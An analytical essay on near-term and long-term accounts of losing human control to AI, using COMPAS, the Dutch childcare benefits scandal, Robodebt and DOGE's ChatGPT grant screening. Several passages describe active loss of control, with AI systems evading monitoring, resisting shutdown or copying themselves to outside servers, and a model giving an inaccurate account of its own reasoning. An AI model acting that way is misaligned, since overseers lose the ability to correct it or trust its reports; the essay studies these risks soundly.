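# Near-term and long-term accounts of losing human control to AI

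## The two accounts and what they mean by losing control

Researchers, AI companies and governments use "loss of control" for situations in which humans can no longer direct artificial intelligence (AI), or can no longer direct their own affairs because of it. People who warn about it have two different situations in mind. In the first, a woman applies for housing benefit and is refused. The official at the counter can see that a computer gave her claim a high risk score but cannot tell her what raised it, and neither can the official's manager or the firm that supplied the software. The second situation lies in the future. AI systems set prices, grant credit, draft laws and write most of what people read, each relying on the others' output. The public and its government come to dislike where this is heading, but they cannot change it through any government office, by voting or by switching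 the systems off.

In the near-term account, the loss of control that matters is that AI already makes or guides decisions that the people affected or responsible cannot explain or correct. In the long-term account, it is a future in which AI systems together steer society and humans cannot regain control of its direction.

Some writers hold both accounts. In *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks, the historian Yuval Noah Harari warns that humanity may end up inside "a web of unfathomable algorithms" that manages people's lives and reshapes their politics, and that people will be able neither to understand nor to stop. He then turns to the present, in which computers already decide who gets a mortgage, a job or a prison term. The book's prison case, as Stuart Jeffries recounts in *I, Algorithm*, is that of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced to six years after a scoring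 program rated him at high risk of reoffending. Harari connects the present to his warning by saying that the trend towards such decisions "will only increase and accelerate", but the prologue gives little argument for that forecast.

Harari makes a fuller argument in an interview with Nathan Gardels, *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*. He compares AI to a corporate tax lawyer, who would be helpless on the savannah but is formidable inside the American legal system. AI systems do not need to build an army if banks, ministries and media companies give them posts. Harari expects billions of these "AI bureaucrats" and thinks nobody could switch them off, since that would mean shutting down the world's hospitals, schools and armies. He likens it to trying to pull the plug on the Industrial Revolution. The comparison is a good one, but it also supports the other side. Nobody abruptly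 ended the use of coal, but governments cut its smoke over several decades, one chimney and one city at a time. Even if a sudden general shutdown is impossible, as Harari argues, AI systems might still be corrected piece by piece.

### Models, agents and networks

The software behind the refused claim is probably a machine-learning model, which is trained on past cases rather than programmed with handwritten rules. Developers collect cases whose outcomes they know, and a training program adjusts the numbers inside the model, of which there may be hundreds or many billions, until its outputs match those outcomes as closely as possible. Frank Robinson's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* gives the example of X-rays, where each image is matched with a confirmed diagnosis. A fraud model is trained the same way, on old claims and the results of their investigations. It gives each new claim a score,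 say 0.82, and somebody in the office has to choose the score above which a claim gets stopped.

A decision is opaque to a person who cannot find out or understand the grounds for it. This can happen with a large model, whose developers can print out every number inside it and still be unable to explain the 0.82 in terms the claimant could dispute. It can also happen with an easy formula, for example when the supplier keeps it secret.

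To build an AI agent, developers connect a model, now usually a large language model, to tools such as a browser, a database or a payment system, and give it a goal. The software picks an action, carries it out, reads the result and picks the next one, often with no person approving each step. An agent in the benefits office could request bank records, write to the claimant and close the file. Harari uses the word more loosely, for anything that makes decisions by itself, so he would also count the scoring model, which only returns a number. This looser usage draws attention away from the people who chose to use a score, set the cut-off and decided what happens above it, and who could change those decisions.

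An AI network is a group of AI systems that exchange information and act on one another's outputs, so the results depend on the whole network rather than any one system. Suppose a benefits office's model flags a claimant for fraud. A bank's lending model uses that flag as an input, and the bank refuses her a loan. A letting agency's screening model uses the refusal as an input, and she loses the tenancy. The benefits office's model then treats the lost tenancy as a sign of an unreliable address. No single system caused her situation, and she would still be stuck even if every operator could fully explain its own model.

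Harari told Gardels that the AI of 2024 was brilliant in one narrow field and idiotic outside it, a description that is now dated. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers only general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do a wide variety of tasks. The worry about networks still applies, because it depends on where institutions place AI systems and how they connect them, and even narrow systems are enough to raise it.

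### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

The labels "near-term" and "long-term" cause much confusion because each combines four separate matters: when the technology exists, when the harm occurs, how certain the harm is, and how severe it is.

The terms "near-term" and "long-term" have settled definitions. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) takes them from the researcher Seth Baum. Near-term AI already exists or is in development with "a clear path to being built and deployed". Long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence. Mid-term AI falls between the two, with some overlap at the edges. These definitions depend on what can be built and how capable it is, not on dates, so systems change category over time. For example, agents that work for hours unaided were mid-term AI at best when the paper was written,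 and companies now sell them.

These definitions do not specify when the harm occurs, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's thesis depends on that. They borrow the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of an existential risk factor, which would not itself destroy humanity's future but makes such a catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. A war between great powers is the usual example. They argue that existing AI can be a risk factor too. A sense that the United States and China are racing for AI could weaken cooperation between them, tempt developers to skimp on safety and eventually raise the chance of armed conflict. In this case, the harm from existing technology may be enormous but far off. They show how these links could connect but do not estimate how strong any of them is, and they set aside the ways in which AI might reduce the same dangers.

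The two framings differ in the kind of certainty they allow as well as the degree. For the near-term framing, an auditor can measure how often a benefits office wrongly refuses people by checking a thousand old files. For the long-term framing, Harari cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which more than a third gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. It is useful to know what researchers believe, but there is no record of past cases to check their beliefs against.

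People who give priority to the long-term framing often answer that the severity of the harm makes up for doubt about whether it will happen. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen repeat this argument, which goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, so a very large loss can matter a great deal even if it is very unlikely. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a harm to 8 billion people has the same expected loss as a certain harm of the same kind to 8 million. The arithmetic is correct, but no observation rules out a probability of one in ten thousand instead, which would make the expected loss ten times smaller.

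| | Technology | When the harm falls | How certain | How severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A benefit refused on a score nobody can explain | Exists | Now | Auditors can count cases | Grave for the claimant, slight for the country |
| Existing AI feeding an arms race (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen) | Exists | Years later, if ever | A plausible chain, with no estimate | Possibly catastrophic |
| AI systems steering economy and state beyond recall | Exists in part | Later, perhaps by degrees | A disputed forecast | A whole society, perhaps for good |

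A person can therefore hold the long-term framing without expecting AI to become smarter than the systems already on sale, and someone who holds the near-term framing can still think the harm is large.

### What it takes to be in control

Both accounts need some notion of what people stand to lose. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that most writing on the subject leaves this out, and they offer a definition. People are in control if they can choose goals that are within plausible reach and "not a foregone conclusion", and then reach them reliably. By this definition, nobody can be in control of travelling faster than light, because it is impossible, or of winning the lottery honestly, because it is possible but not reliable. Humanity is also not in control of the sunrise, because it would happen anyway.

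In the definition, control belongs to an *entity*, which sets goals and uses a *system* to reach them. The definition does not use the phrase "control over". Chin and colleagues mention a farmer who has mastered his fields and brings in a great harvest, but will still go hungry because he cannot cook. The entity can be a person, a company, a government or a group as loose as the community of mathematicians. It can also be part of its own system, as a teacher is part of how a class learns.

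Being in control then requires four things, which can be illustrated with a hypothetical benefits office and invented numbers. The office must pay everyone legally entitled to benefits while also stopping fraud, and it has bought a fraud-detection model.

The office must first be able to set goals and to change them when they fail or are no longer worth pursuing. Chin and colleagues arrange goals in a hierarchy, with ideals at the top, followed by strategic, tactical and operational goals. The cut-off score is an operational goal, and buying software tends to fix operational goals in place. The developers trained the model to pick out claims that resemble past frauds. If a new minister decides that wrongful refusals are worse than missed fraud, someone may have to reopen the contract, gather different data and retrain the model. An office that cannot make these changes may keep reliably meeting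 a target that is no longer its own choice.

The office also needs a working *control loop*, in which it senses what is going on, decides, intervenes, and senses again, including what its last intervention did. Chin and colleagues take the loop from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In the benefits office, the weak part is likely to be sensing the results of past decisions. If the office wrongly refuses a claimant who does not appeal, its data does not record the error. Claims with low scores go through without investigation, so missed frauds do not show up either. Investigators find fraud mainly among the claims the model flagged, and their findings become training data for its next version. Chin and colleagues also draw on a theorem of Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, according to which a good regulator must contain a model of whatever it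 regulates. An official who sees only a score of 0.82 from someone else's model, with no grounds for it, does not have her own model of the claimant.

Control also depends on capacity. Ashby's *law of requisite variety* holds, roughly, that a system must have as many responses available as its surroundings have ways of upsetting it. A heating system fails this test if it is too weak for a blizzard or reads the temperature only once a year. Suppose the office handles 100,000 claims a year, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and the model catches 80 per cent of the frauds and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest claims. It will flag 800 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones, so about 86 per cent of the flags are mistakes. Ten officials who can each examine four files properly in a week will get through about 2,000 of the 5,750 flagged claims in a year, so the rest wait or somebody approves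 the model's score without reading the file.

Hiring more officials might not solve the problem. Chin and colleagues distinguish a system's intrinsic variety, which is what it can do, from its effective variety, which is what it will actually do. Only effective variety counts toward meeting Ashby's law of requisite variety. An official may have full legal power to overrule an AI system's score but rarely use it, because overruling requires a supervisor's signature and the daily quota leaves no time to get one.

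Finally, the sub-goals of the different parts must fit the goals above them and must not conflict with one another. The model's sub-goal, flagging cases that resemble past frauds, serves the office only as far as the past investigations were fair and accurate. A contractor who earns a fee for each recovered payment wants more flags, while a payments team that managers judge on speed wants fewer. Researchers call an AI system misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend. Chin and colleagues apply the term to the Dutch cases in which software wrongly flagged benefits applicants for fraud. Those cases did not require a machine with intentions of its own, which the word "misalignment" often suggests.

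Some social theorists would reject the whole exercise. Chin and colleagues discuss Watson and Brezovec, who hold that outsiders can perturb a political system but not command it, and mention Lee's argument that humans cannot lose a control they never had. They answer that people who watch how a society works and shape its conditions accordingly already meet most of the definition, and that without the word "control" we couldn't distinguish a government that can still steer from one that cannot. This seems right for comparing degrees of control, but it gives less support to the idea of taking the direction *back*, which assumes that somebody used to have it. Nobody directed languages, fashions or world markets before AI either, so there was fairly little control at that scale to lose.

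Because this definition of control is so broad, it is much more useful for identifying a loss of control than for deciding whether the loss is alarming. Chin and colleagues let context determine what counts as "plausible" and "reliable", and they accept that situations in which people could lose control, in their sense, have existed for a long time. A bus strike would be one example.

### Who has lost it, and at what level

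Under this definition, the claim that "humans are losing control" is incomplete. Chin and colleagues insist that it also specify who is or is not in control, and at what level. In the benefits office, the answer differs for each person concerned.

The claimant has lost control over whether she can pay the rent. In particular, she lacks contestability, the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed. The official has lost control over the file. If the ministry's goal was to cut spending, it now reaches that goal more reliably than before. Parliament, which passed the law that entitled the claimant to the money, is not getting what it voted for and may not know it. Humanity as a whole has not lost control. Chin and colleagues make the general point that a loss of control at a lower level need not cause a loss at a higher one.

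So part of what people describe as losing control to machines is a transfer of control between people, from claimants and front-line staff to whoever sets the target and owns the software. This matters for the remedy because, if the ministry is content with the system, nobody inside it has much reason to open the model to scrutiny, however easy that would be.

The reverse case is harder to picture. AI systems could steer a society as a whole while every decision came with a clear, accurate explanation and a working right of appeal. People would choose their flats, films and friends much as before and get justice in each case, but they would have no say in where those decisions took society as a whole. Equally, people could keep control over society even if a particular official could not explain a particular refusal. The two losses are therefore separate ideas, whether or not one causes the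 other.

### Losing control of AI and losing control because of it

Most published definitions concern losing control *of an AI system*. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed several of them. A RAND report on emergency preparedness describes human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI, and a statement by scientists meeting in Shanghai describes systems that operate outside anyone's control. Some definitions require the system to be superintelligent, while others require only that it be sufficiently capable. Definitions also differ on reversibility, meaning whether people can still withdraw or change a system once they decide to, and at what cost and delay. The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in 2025, requires that there be no clear path to regaining control, whereas the definition in the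 European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that the loss is permanent. Stix and colleagues also looked at how other industries use the phrase, but found little that helped define it for AI. In car safety it can mean a skid, and in cybersecurity a leak of personal data.

Losing control *over society* is different because it concerns things people want for themselves, such as food, courts that establish facts, or tolerable politics. Chin and colleagues observe that writers often imply that losing control of AI leads to losing control over society without explaining how. Either can happen alone. If an agent copies itself to an outside server and its developers cannot delete it, they have lost control of it, but the rest of the world may be unaffected. In an example from Chin and colleagues, courts that have to sift through floods of AI-generated fake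 evidence may lose their ability to reach sound verdicts, even though every tool involved did what its user asked and no AI gained control.

The same contrast separates active from passive loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems act to undermine human control, for instance by evading monitoring or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, humans lose it by relying broadly on AI for decisions and other social functions, without any AI acting against them. The refused benefit is a small example of passive loss. The long-term framing includes both kinds. A takeover by misaligned systems is active, while gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and states step by step as AI replaces their participation, can be passive throughout. Harari's language suggests both kinds. The "AI overlords" in the book sound active, but the AI bureaucrats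 in the interview hold posts that people gave them.

If unexplained decisions do lead to a loss of control over society, the loss is more likely to be passive, since the refused claim is already a step in that direction and a fraud score cannot take anything over. Relying on such decisions could still make an active loss more likely. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability" in which advanced AI systems have, or could obtain, enough access, permissions and capability to cause loss of control as soon as something goes wrong, through misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. Institutions that are used to acting on outputs they cannot check would plausibly grant such permissions more quickly, but this is a conjecture, and the definition of passive loss does not require it.

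Official reports put the kinds of loss under separate headings. Bengio and colleagues list loss of control under risks from malfunctions, and risks to human autonomy under systemic risks. The refused claimant's case fits neither heading very well. A fraud model built for one purpose is not the general-purpose AI that the report covers, and the 2026 edition dropped bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition covered, to concentrate on risks at the frontier of capability.

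### Degrees of loss

A definition of losing control that is broad enough to include a bus strike also needs a scale. Stix and colleagues propose one for AI with two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it is under way. They took 12 concrete scenarios from the literature, scored each from 0 to 100 on both axes using economic impact as a proxy, and used the results to distinguish three degrees of loss of control.

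*Deviation* covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are fairly easy to contain. Their economic damage falls below the threshold that American agencies use to identify events of national importance. *Bounded loss of control* covers events that cause great damage or suffering and that people can contain only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. *Strict loss of control* covers only permanent events of the greatest severity, such as human extinction. Stix and colleagues say that the boundaries are meant to aid intuition and that the numbers on the axes are arbitrary.

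This scheme is sensible for a security planner who has to decide which alarms deserve a response, but it suits the two framings less well. A wrongful refusal of benefits, if it counts as loss of control of an AI system at all, is classed as a deviation. Thousands of them together might still be classed as one, because the sums that poor households live on are very small in national accounts. Someone who holds the near-term framing will object that choosing this measure settles the argument in advance, because it doesn't capture how severe the harm is to the claimant.

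Stix and colleagues also exclude the passive form of long-term loss of control, human disempowerment, citing its "uncertain nature" in a footnote. Economic impact would have been a poor measure of it in any case. If AI systems steered a society that grew richer every year but could not change direction, the outcome would score near the top for persistence and might show no economic loss.

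## Decisions that nobody can explain

An official may be unable to tell a claimant why her score is high for any of three reasons. The supplier may refuse to disclose the formula. The official may have the formula but lack the training to read it. Or even specialists with the formula and unlimited time may be unable to follow how it turned the claimant's details into a score of 0.82. Jenna Burrell distinguished these three sources of opacity in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), an article about machine-learning systems that classify people and messages.

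Companies deliberately keep formulas secret from competitors, and governments keep them secret from people who might use them to cheat. Disclosure would solve this problem, even if only an auditor sworn to confidentiality saw the formula. Lack of expertise is a barrier even after publication, because most people cannot read code or statistics. A claimant can overcome it by finding an expert. Complexity remains a problem even when experts have full access. Burrell attributes it to a mismatch between the mathematics of models with very many inputs and the way people reason. An institution that wants to avoid it has to choose a simpler model.

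### Why a trained model has no short list of reasons

Suppose a benefits office scored claimants on a paper sheet, with 20 points for a recent change of address, 15 for irregular income and 10 for a missing document. A claimant with 45 points could see from the sheet how she got them, because each item adds the same number of points whatever else is true of her.

A neural network, a common kind of machine-learning model, does not have this property. It consists of layers of small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights fixed in training, adds the results and applies a nonlinear function to the total, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. Because of these functions, the effect of one fact depends on the others. A recent move might raise the score of a tenant with irregular income and lower that of a pensioner. Even 20 yes-or-no facts have 1,048,576 possible combinations,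 and the model may treat any of them differently. A complete explanation of the 0.82 would have to include the whole calculation, so a short one leaves out most of it.

No developer chose any of the model's weights for a reason. A second training run from a different starting point can produce quite different weights with about the same accuracy. Burrell's examples include a spam filter that gives each word a weight. Anyone can look up the weight for "click", but the filter reaches its verdict by adding up many small weights, and that sum does not resemble a reason a person would give.

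Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model produces its answers by examining its internal activity. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen and colleagues) and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues), two connected papers published by the AI company Anthropic in March 2025, give a good idea of how far the field had come. A single unit in a language model usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts, so looking at units one by one reveals little. The researchers therefore trained a second, more readable model to imitate the first one's internal activity using a much larger set of "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. They then traced which features influenced which others while the model answered a prompt. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and led to the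 answer Austin. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the answer changed to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the Texas features had produced the original answer.

The method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Even on short prompts, it captured only a fraction of the computation. A person needed a few hours to understand the result for a few dozen words, and a benefits file can run to many pages. An office cannot simply ask the model for its reasons either. The model the researchers studied added 36 and 59 by estimating the sum and working out the last digit separately. When the researchers asked how it had done this, it described carrying the one, as taught in schools.

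Most public bodies could avoid this difficulty for the kind of decision discussed here. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that a simple model that anyone can check is often about as accurate as an opaque one when the data are a table of meaningful facts about people. If she is right, complexity is much less of an excuse for an unexplained fraud score, though it is still a reason to worry about language models that read whole files.

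### The argument and its weak points

People who hold the near-term framing usually argue that institutions act on outputs they cannot explain, and that without reasons, nobody can find the errors or challenge them. They conclude that the people affected lose control of the decision, and that eventually the people in charge do too. Parts of this argument are common in academic work. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) reviewed 86 papers and listed opaque AI networks and unclear responsibility among the sources of large-scale risk, though they did not judge how plausible the papers' descriptions were.

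Institutions do act on outputs they cannot explain, but in very different ways. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* lists systems ranging from those that make the final decision, to those that recommend one to an official, to those that only automate part of the fact-finding.

A sceptic will also point out that people can't always explain their own decisions. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court noted that questions such as how long to supervise an offender had often been left to "a judge's intuition". Even when people give reasons, the reasons may be wrong. In a study that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. When asked why, none mentioned its position.

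This objection defeats any version of the argument that treats human judgment as transparent. But a stated reason can be useful even if it doesn't accurately describe how the judge reached the decision. If a judge writes that a defendant has four previous convictions, the defendant can show that he has three, and the next defendant with three can ask for the same treatment. With only a score, neither defendant has anything to dispute. A fault in a model also affects every office that uses it, whereas a harsh official affects only her own caseload.

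Outsiders can look for errors in a program's decisions by checking them against outcomes, which weakens the claim that errors stay hidden without reasons. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica studied about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom a commercial program called COMPAS had scored for their risk of reoffending. The journalists did not have the program's formula, but they compared its scores with later arrests and concluded that it was far more likely to mistakenly rate black defendants as high-risk than white defendants. The supplier disputed the analysis.

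In 2019 the ethicist Alex John London argued that accuracy can matter more than explanation in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked. By the same logic, an office should use a model that makes half as many mistakes as its staff, even if nobody can explain the model's decisions.

That is persuasive when someone records how each case turned out and the decision is meant only to address the predicted outcome. Sentencing doesn't meet the second condition because it is also meant to punish and deter, and even a perfect forecast of reoffending would not show what punishment a crime deserves. Audits also go out of date. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* lists new pretrial detention rules, a changed jail population and the COVID-19 pandemic among the reasons to test the program again after a 2020 study.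 And even if an audit shows that a model is right nine times in ten, that does little to help a claimant show that it was wrong in her case.

Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that what looks like a machine's decision always rests on objectives, limits and permissions that people chose. They raise the point to stop organisations from escaping blame, but it also counts against the idea that those in charge have lost control when nobody can explain a model's decisions. A minister can still raise the cut-off score or withdraw the model without understanding how it works.

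To do so, she would have to know that something was wrong. She learns much of this through complaints and appeals, and a claimant who was given no reasons for a decision has little to put in an appeal. The near-term argument therefore depends on whether errors are reported to the people in charge, which varies between institutions. One way to test the argument on real cases is to ask what would have changed if the method had been open and simple from the start.

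### Eric Loomis and the secret score

Wisconsin prosecutors believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included a COMPAS risk assessment with three scores, all of them high. The report also included a warning that risk scores should not determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless urged the judge to use the scores in sentencing, and the judge named the risk assessment among his reasons for ruling out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years of confinement followed by five of supervision.

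Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, treats the weights as a trade secret. Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report, including his 12 previous arrests, but not how much each one counted or whom the program had compared him with. An expert witness for the defence testified that the court did not know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

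In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS, provided that the score did not decide the sentence and that every report carried written warnings: that the weights were secret, that the scores described groups rather than individuals, that some studies had raised questions about race, that nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population, and that its developer had not designed it for sentencing. According to the Wisconsin Department of Corrections' January 2016 memo *COMPAS Wisconsin norming*, the program had been in use statewide for more than four years before attention turned to comparing offenders with a local population.

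Neither Loomis nor the judges could find out whether his score was accurate. No error ever surfaced, and the score may have been correct. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been "a significant problem", and that lawyers for both sides could answer few of the court's questions. The court had made this worse by refusing a brief that Northpointe offered on how the program worked.

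COMPAS was opaque mainly because its workings were secret. Abrahamson cited a study in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of previous arrests did as well as COMPAS. A judge could explain such a model to a defendant in a minute. COMPAS was also only moderately accurate. In a 2010 California validation study, its general scale scored 0.70 on a measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. This means that if we picked one person who reoffended and one who did not at random, COMPAS would give the reoffender the higher score about seven times in ten.

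It is much less clear whether openness would have changed the sentence. The trial judge later said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS, and the higher court accepted this. His statement is weak evidence, since a judge defending a sentence has reason to say so, but Loomis's record and the shooting charges did give him other grounds. *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism* (Loudermilk Bhatia, 2024), a student thesis using Wisconsin data, found that COMPAS was a valid predictor of reoffending at a general level and that judges departed from its risk levels in sentencing. If so, the defendant lost some control, while the judges kept a good deal of theirs.

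### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays part of the cost of childcare in advance to parents who apply. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials were not told why a score was high. In July 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority had found that the model used whether an applicant was a Dutch national as an indicator of risk, and judged this unlawful and discriminatory.

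The officials were in the same position as the woman at the benefits counter. They had a name and a score, and they had to look for something wrong. Amnesty's account suggests that complexity played some part, since the model changed with its data, but an official would have needed only a list of the model's inputs to object to its use of nationality.

The worst damage came after the scoring, from two practices that the risk model did not create. First, the tax administration read the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid a small part of the costs lost the whole year's benefit. It demanded as much as tens of thousands of euros, sometimes over a missing signature. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld this reading until October 2019. Second, an anti-fraud team treated whole groups of parents as suspect because they used the same childminding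 agency. In 2014 it stopped payments to more than two hundred families at one agency in Eindhoven.

The families' lawyer, the National Ombudsman (in a 2017 report), journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, and a few members of parliament brought the scandal to light over several years. Parents who asked for their own files received largely blacked-out pages. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which blamed ministers, the tax administration and the administrative courts, and also blamed parliament for the harsh law. The government resigned in January 2021. Early official estimates were that about 26,000 parents had been wronged. The authorities have since recognised well over 30,000, and they were still paying compensation in 2025.

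If the model had been open and simple, somebody would probably have noticed years earlier that it used nationality, and officials would have had less reason to assume that a high score meant fraud. But parents with a small gap in their paperwork would still have faced ruin, because the rule that ruined them was written down and the courts had approved it. The case supports the claim that opacity hides errors, but not the stronger claim that unexplained scores were the main cause of the harm.

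### Robodebt: a simple sum and no one checking it

The harm done by Australia's Robodebt scheme is even harder to blame on inscrutable machines, because the scheme's central calculation was simple division. It began in 2015 as a way to recover supposed overpayments of welfare. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) explained that it relied heavily on "income averaging", in which the government took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

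Suppose a student works for half the year at A$2,000 a fortnight, then stops, claims benefits and truthfully reports no income. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 over the whole year and gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, so she appears to have concealed A$13,000. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the commission, points out in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that the method assumed stable earnings all year. Students were especially exposed to this error because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

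According to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, the robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The average was roughly A$4,000 per person. Some of the debts went back to the 2010-11 financial year, for which few people still had payslips. The royal commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

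The error came to light early and often. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how first-level tribunals struck down income averaging numerous times and several oversight agencies held inquiries, while the scheme carried on. People won their own cases but could not make the government stop using the method on everyone else.

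Secrecy caused part of that delay, because claimants lacked information that would have helped them recognise the fault sooner. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that departments explain automated decisions publicly in plain language, release business rules and algorithms for expert scrutiny, and give people a clear path to review. It also recommended a system for publishing important first-level tribunal decisions on social security. Without one, a ruling that averaging was wrong could help the person who had appealed, while others with the same kind of debt never learned of it.

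Most of the Robodebt failure lay outside the automation itself. Of the royal commission's 57 recommendations, only two deal specifically with automated decision-making. Many of the others concern ordinary administration: whether a proposal needs a change in the law, whether ministers see the legal advice, why officials leave unwelcome advice in draft, and whether managers listen to front-line staff. Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, blamed people's poor judgment about what the machine could do. The lawyer Raymond Sun said in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* that Robodebt "was not technically an AI system".

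I would be wrong to conclude that the case is irrelevant to AI.

Officials delegated the calculation of these debts even though they could have checked the arithmetic in an afternoon. An opaque model in the same department would have met even less resistance, because tribunal members could not have seen the mistake so easily. Australia has been slow to act on the lesson. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* describes a public consultation on how to carry out the main recommendation on automation. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) objected to newer automated assessments in which a reviewer can only order the system to make the decision again.

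### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

Language models complicate the argument because they generate reasons on request. In March 2025, two young staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, began choosing grants to cancel at the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds scholarship. Executive orders had told agencies to stop funding work on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and the endowment's staff had already rated its grants for links to DEI.

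According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026), one of the two, Justin Fox, then took the grants that staff had marked as not applicable, gave ChatGPT a short description of each, and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He requested a yes or no and a brief explanation, all in fewer than 120 characters. He did not define DEI and testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. Neither he nor his colleague, Nate Cavanaugh, read the grant applications.

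Some of the answers were absurd. ChatGPT labelled a history of how the plastics industry lobbied American cities "#DEI", with an explanation that mentioned only municipal officials, waste management and infrastructure codes. The judge, Colleen McMahon, suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what DOGE wanted and supplied it. Nobody tested this, and the wording of the question alone explains a good deal, since almost any project on history or culture relates to diversity if the standard is "at all". The wording hardly explains the label on the plastics history, however.

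The written reasons helped Michael McDonald, the endowment's acting chairman, find errors. He saw them in a spreadsheet without knowing that ChatGPT had produced them. On 1 April he told Fox that grants should continue where the stated reason showed no DEI component. He added that the decision was DOGE's, and Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. Their cancellation lists held about 1,477 grants, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived. According to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*, the cancelled grants were worth over $100 million. DOGE staff sent the notices themselves and typed McDonald's name at the bottom. The letter cited the agency's priorities and the President's agenda but gave no reason specific to the recipient's project.

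Scholars' organisations sued in May 2025. The government first produced 27 documents as its complete record, but none showed how anyone had chosen which grants to cancel. After the court ordered a fuller search, the government handed over about 3,700 more, which revealed the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT. McMahon ruled on 7 May 2026, some 13 months after the cancellations. LCW's *Court strikes down grant terminations driven by DOGE review process* reports that she declared the cancellations unlawful and unconstitutional and ordered the government to rescind the notices. The order did not require immediate payment, according to Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE's Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*.

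Nobody can say exactly why ChatGPT produced that hashtag, but anyone who read the explanation could see that it was no ground for cancelling a grant. The grantees could not contest it because the government had not shown it to them, and McDonald could not act on it because DOGE had taken over his decision. Control had passed from an agency with expert reviewers to two people with a spreadsheet, who could have rejected any of ChatGPT's answers. Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* quotes a passage in which McMahon likewise treated the government as responsible, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" and holding that using it excused nothing.

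## Whether explanations and human reviewers restore control

When nobody can explain a decision, lawmakers usually give the affected person a right to the reasons or require a human to check the machine's output. The humanities grants show how each remedy can fail, since the scholars never saw ChatGPT's reasons and the official who did could not overrule DOGE. The European Union has written both remedies into law in unusual detail, so it is a good place to see how much they can do.

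### The right to an explanation in European law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Organisations may still make such decisions if a contract requires it, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

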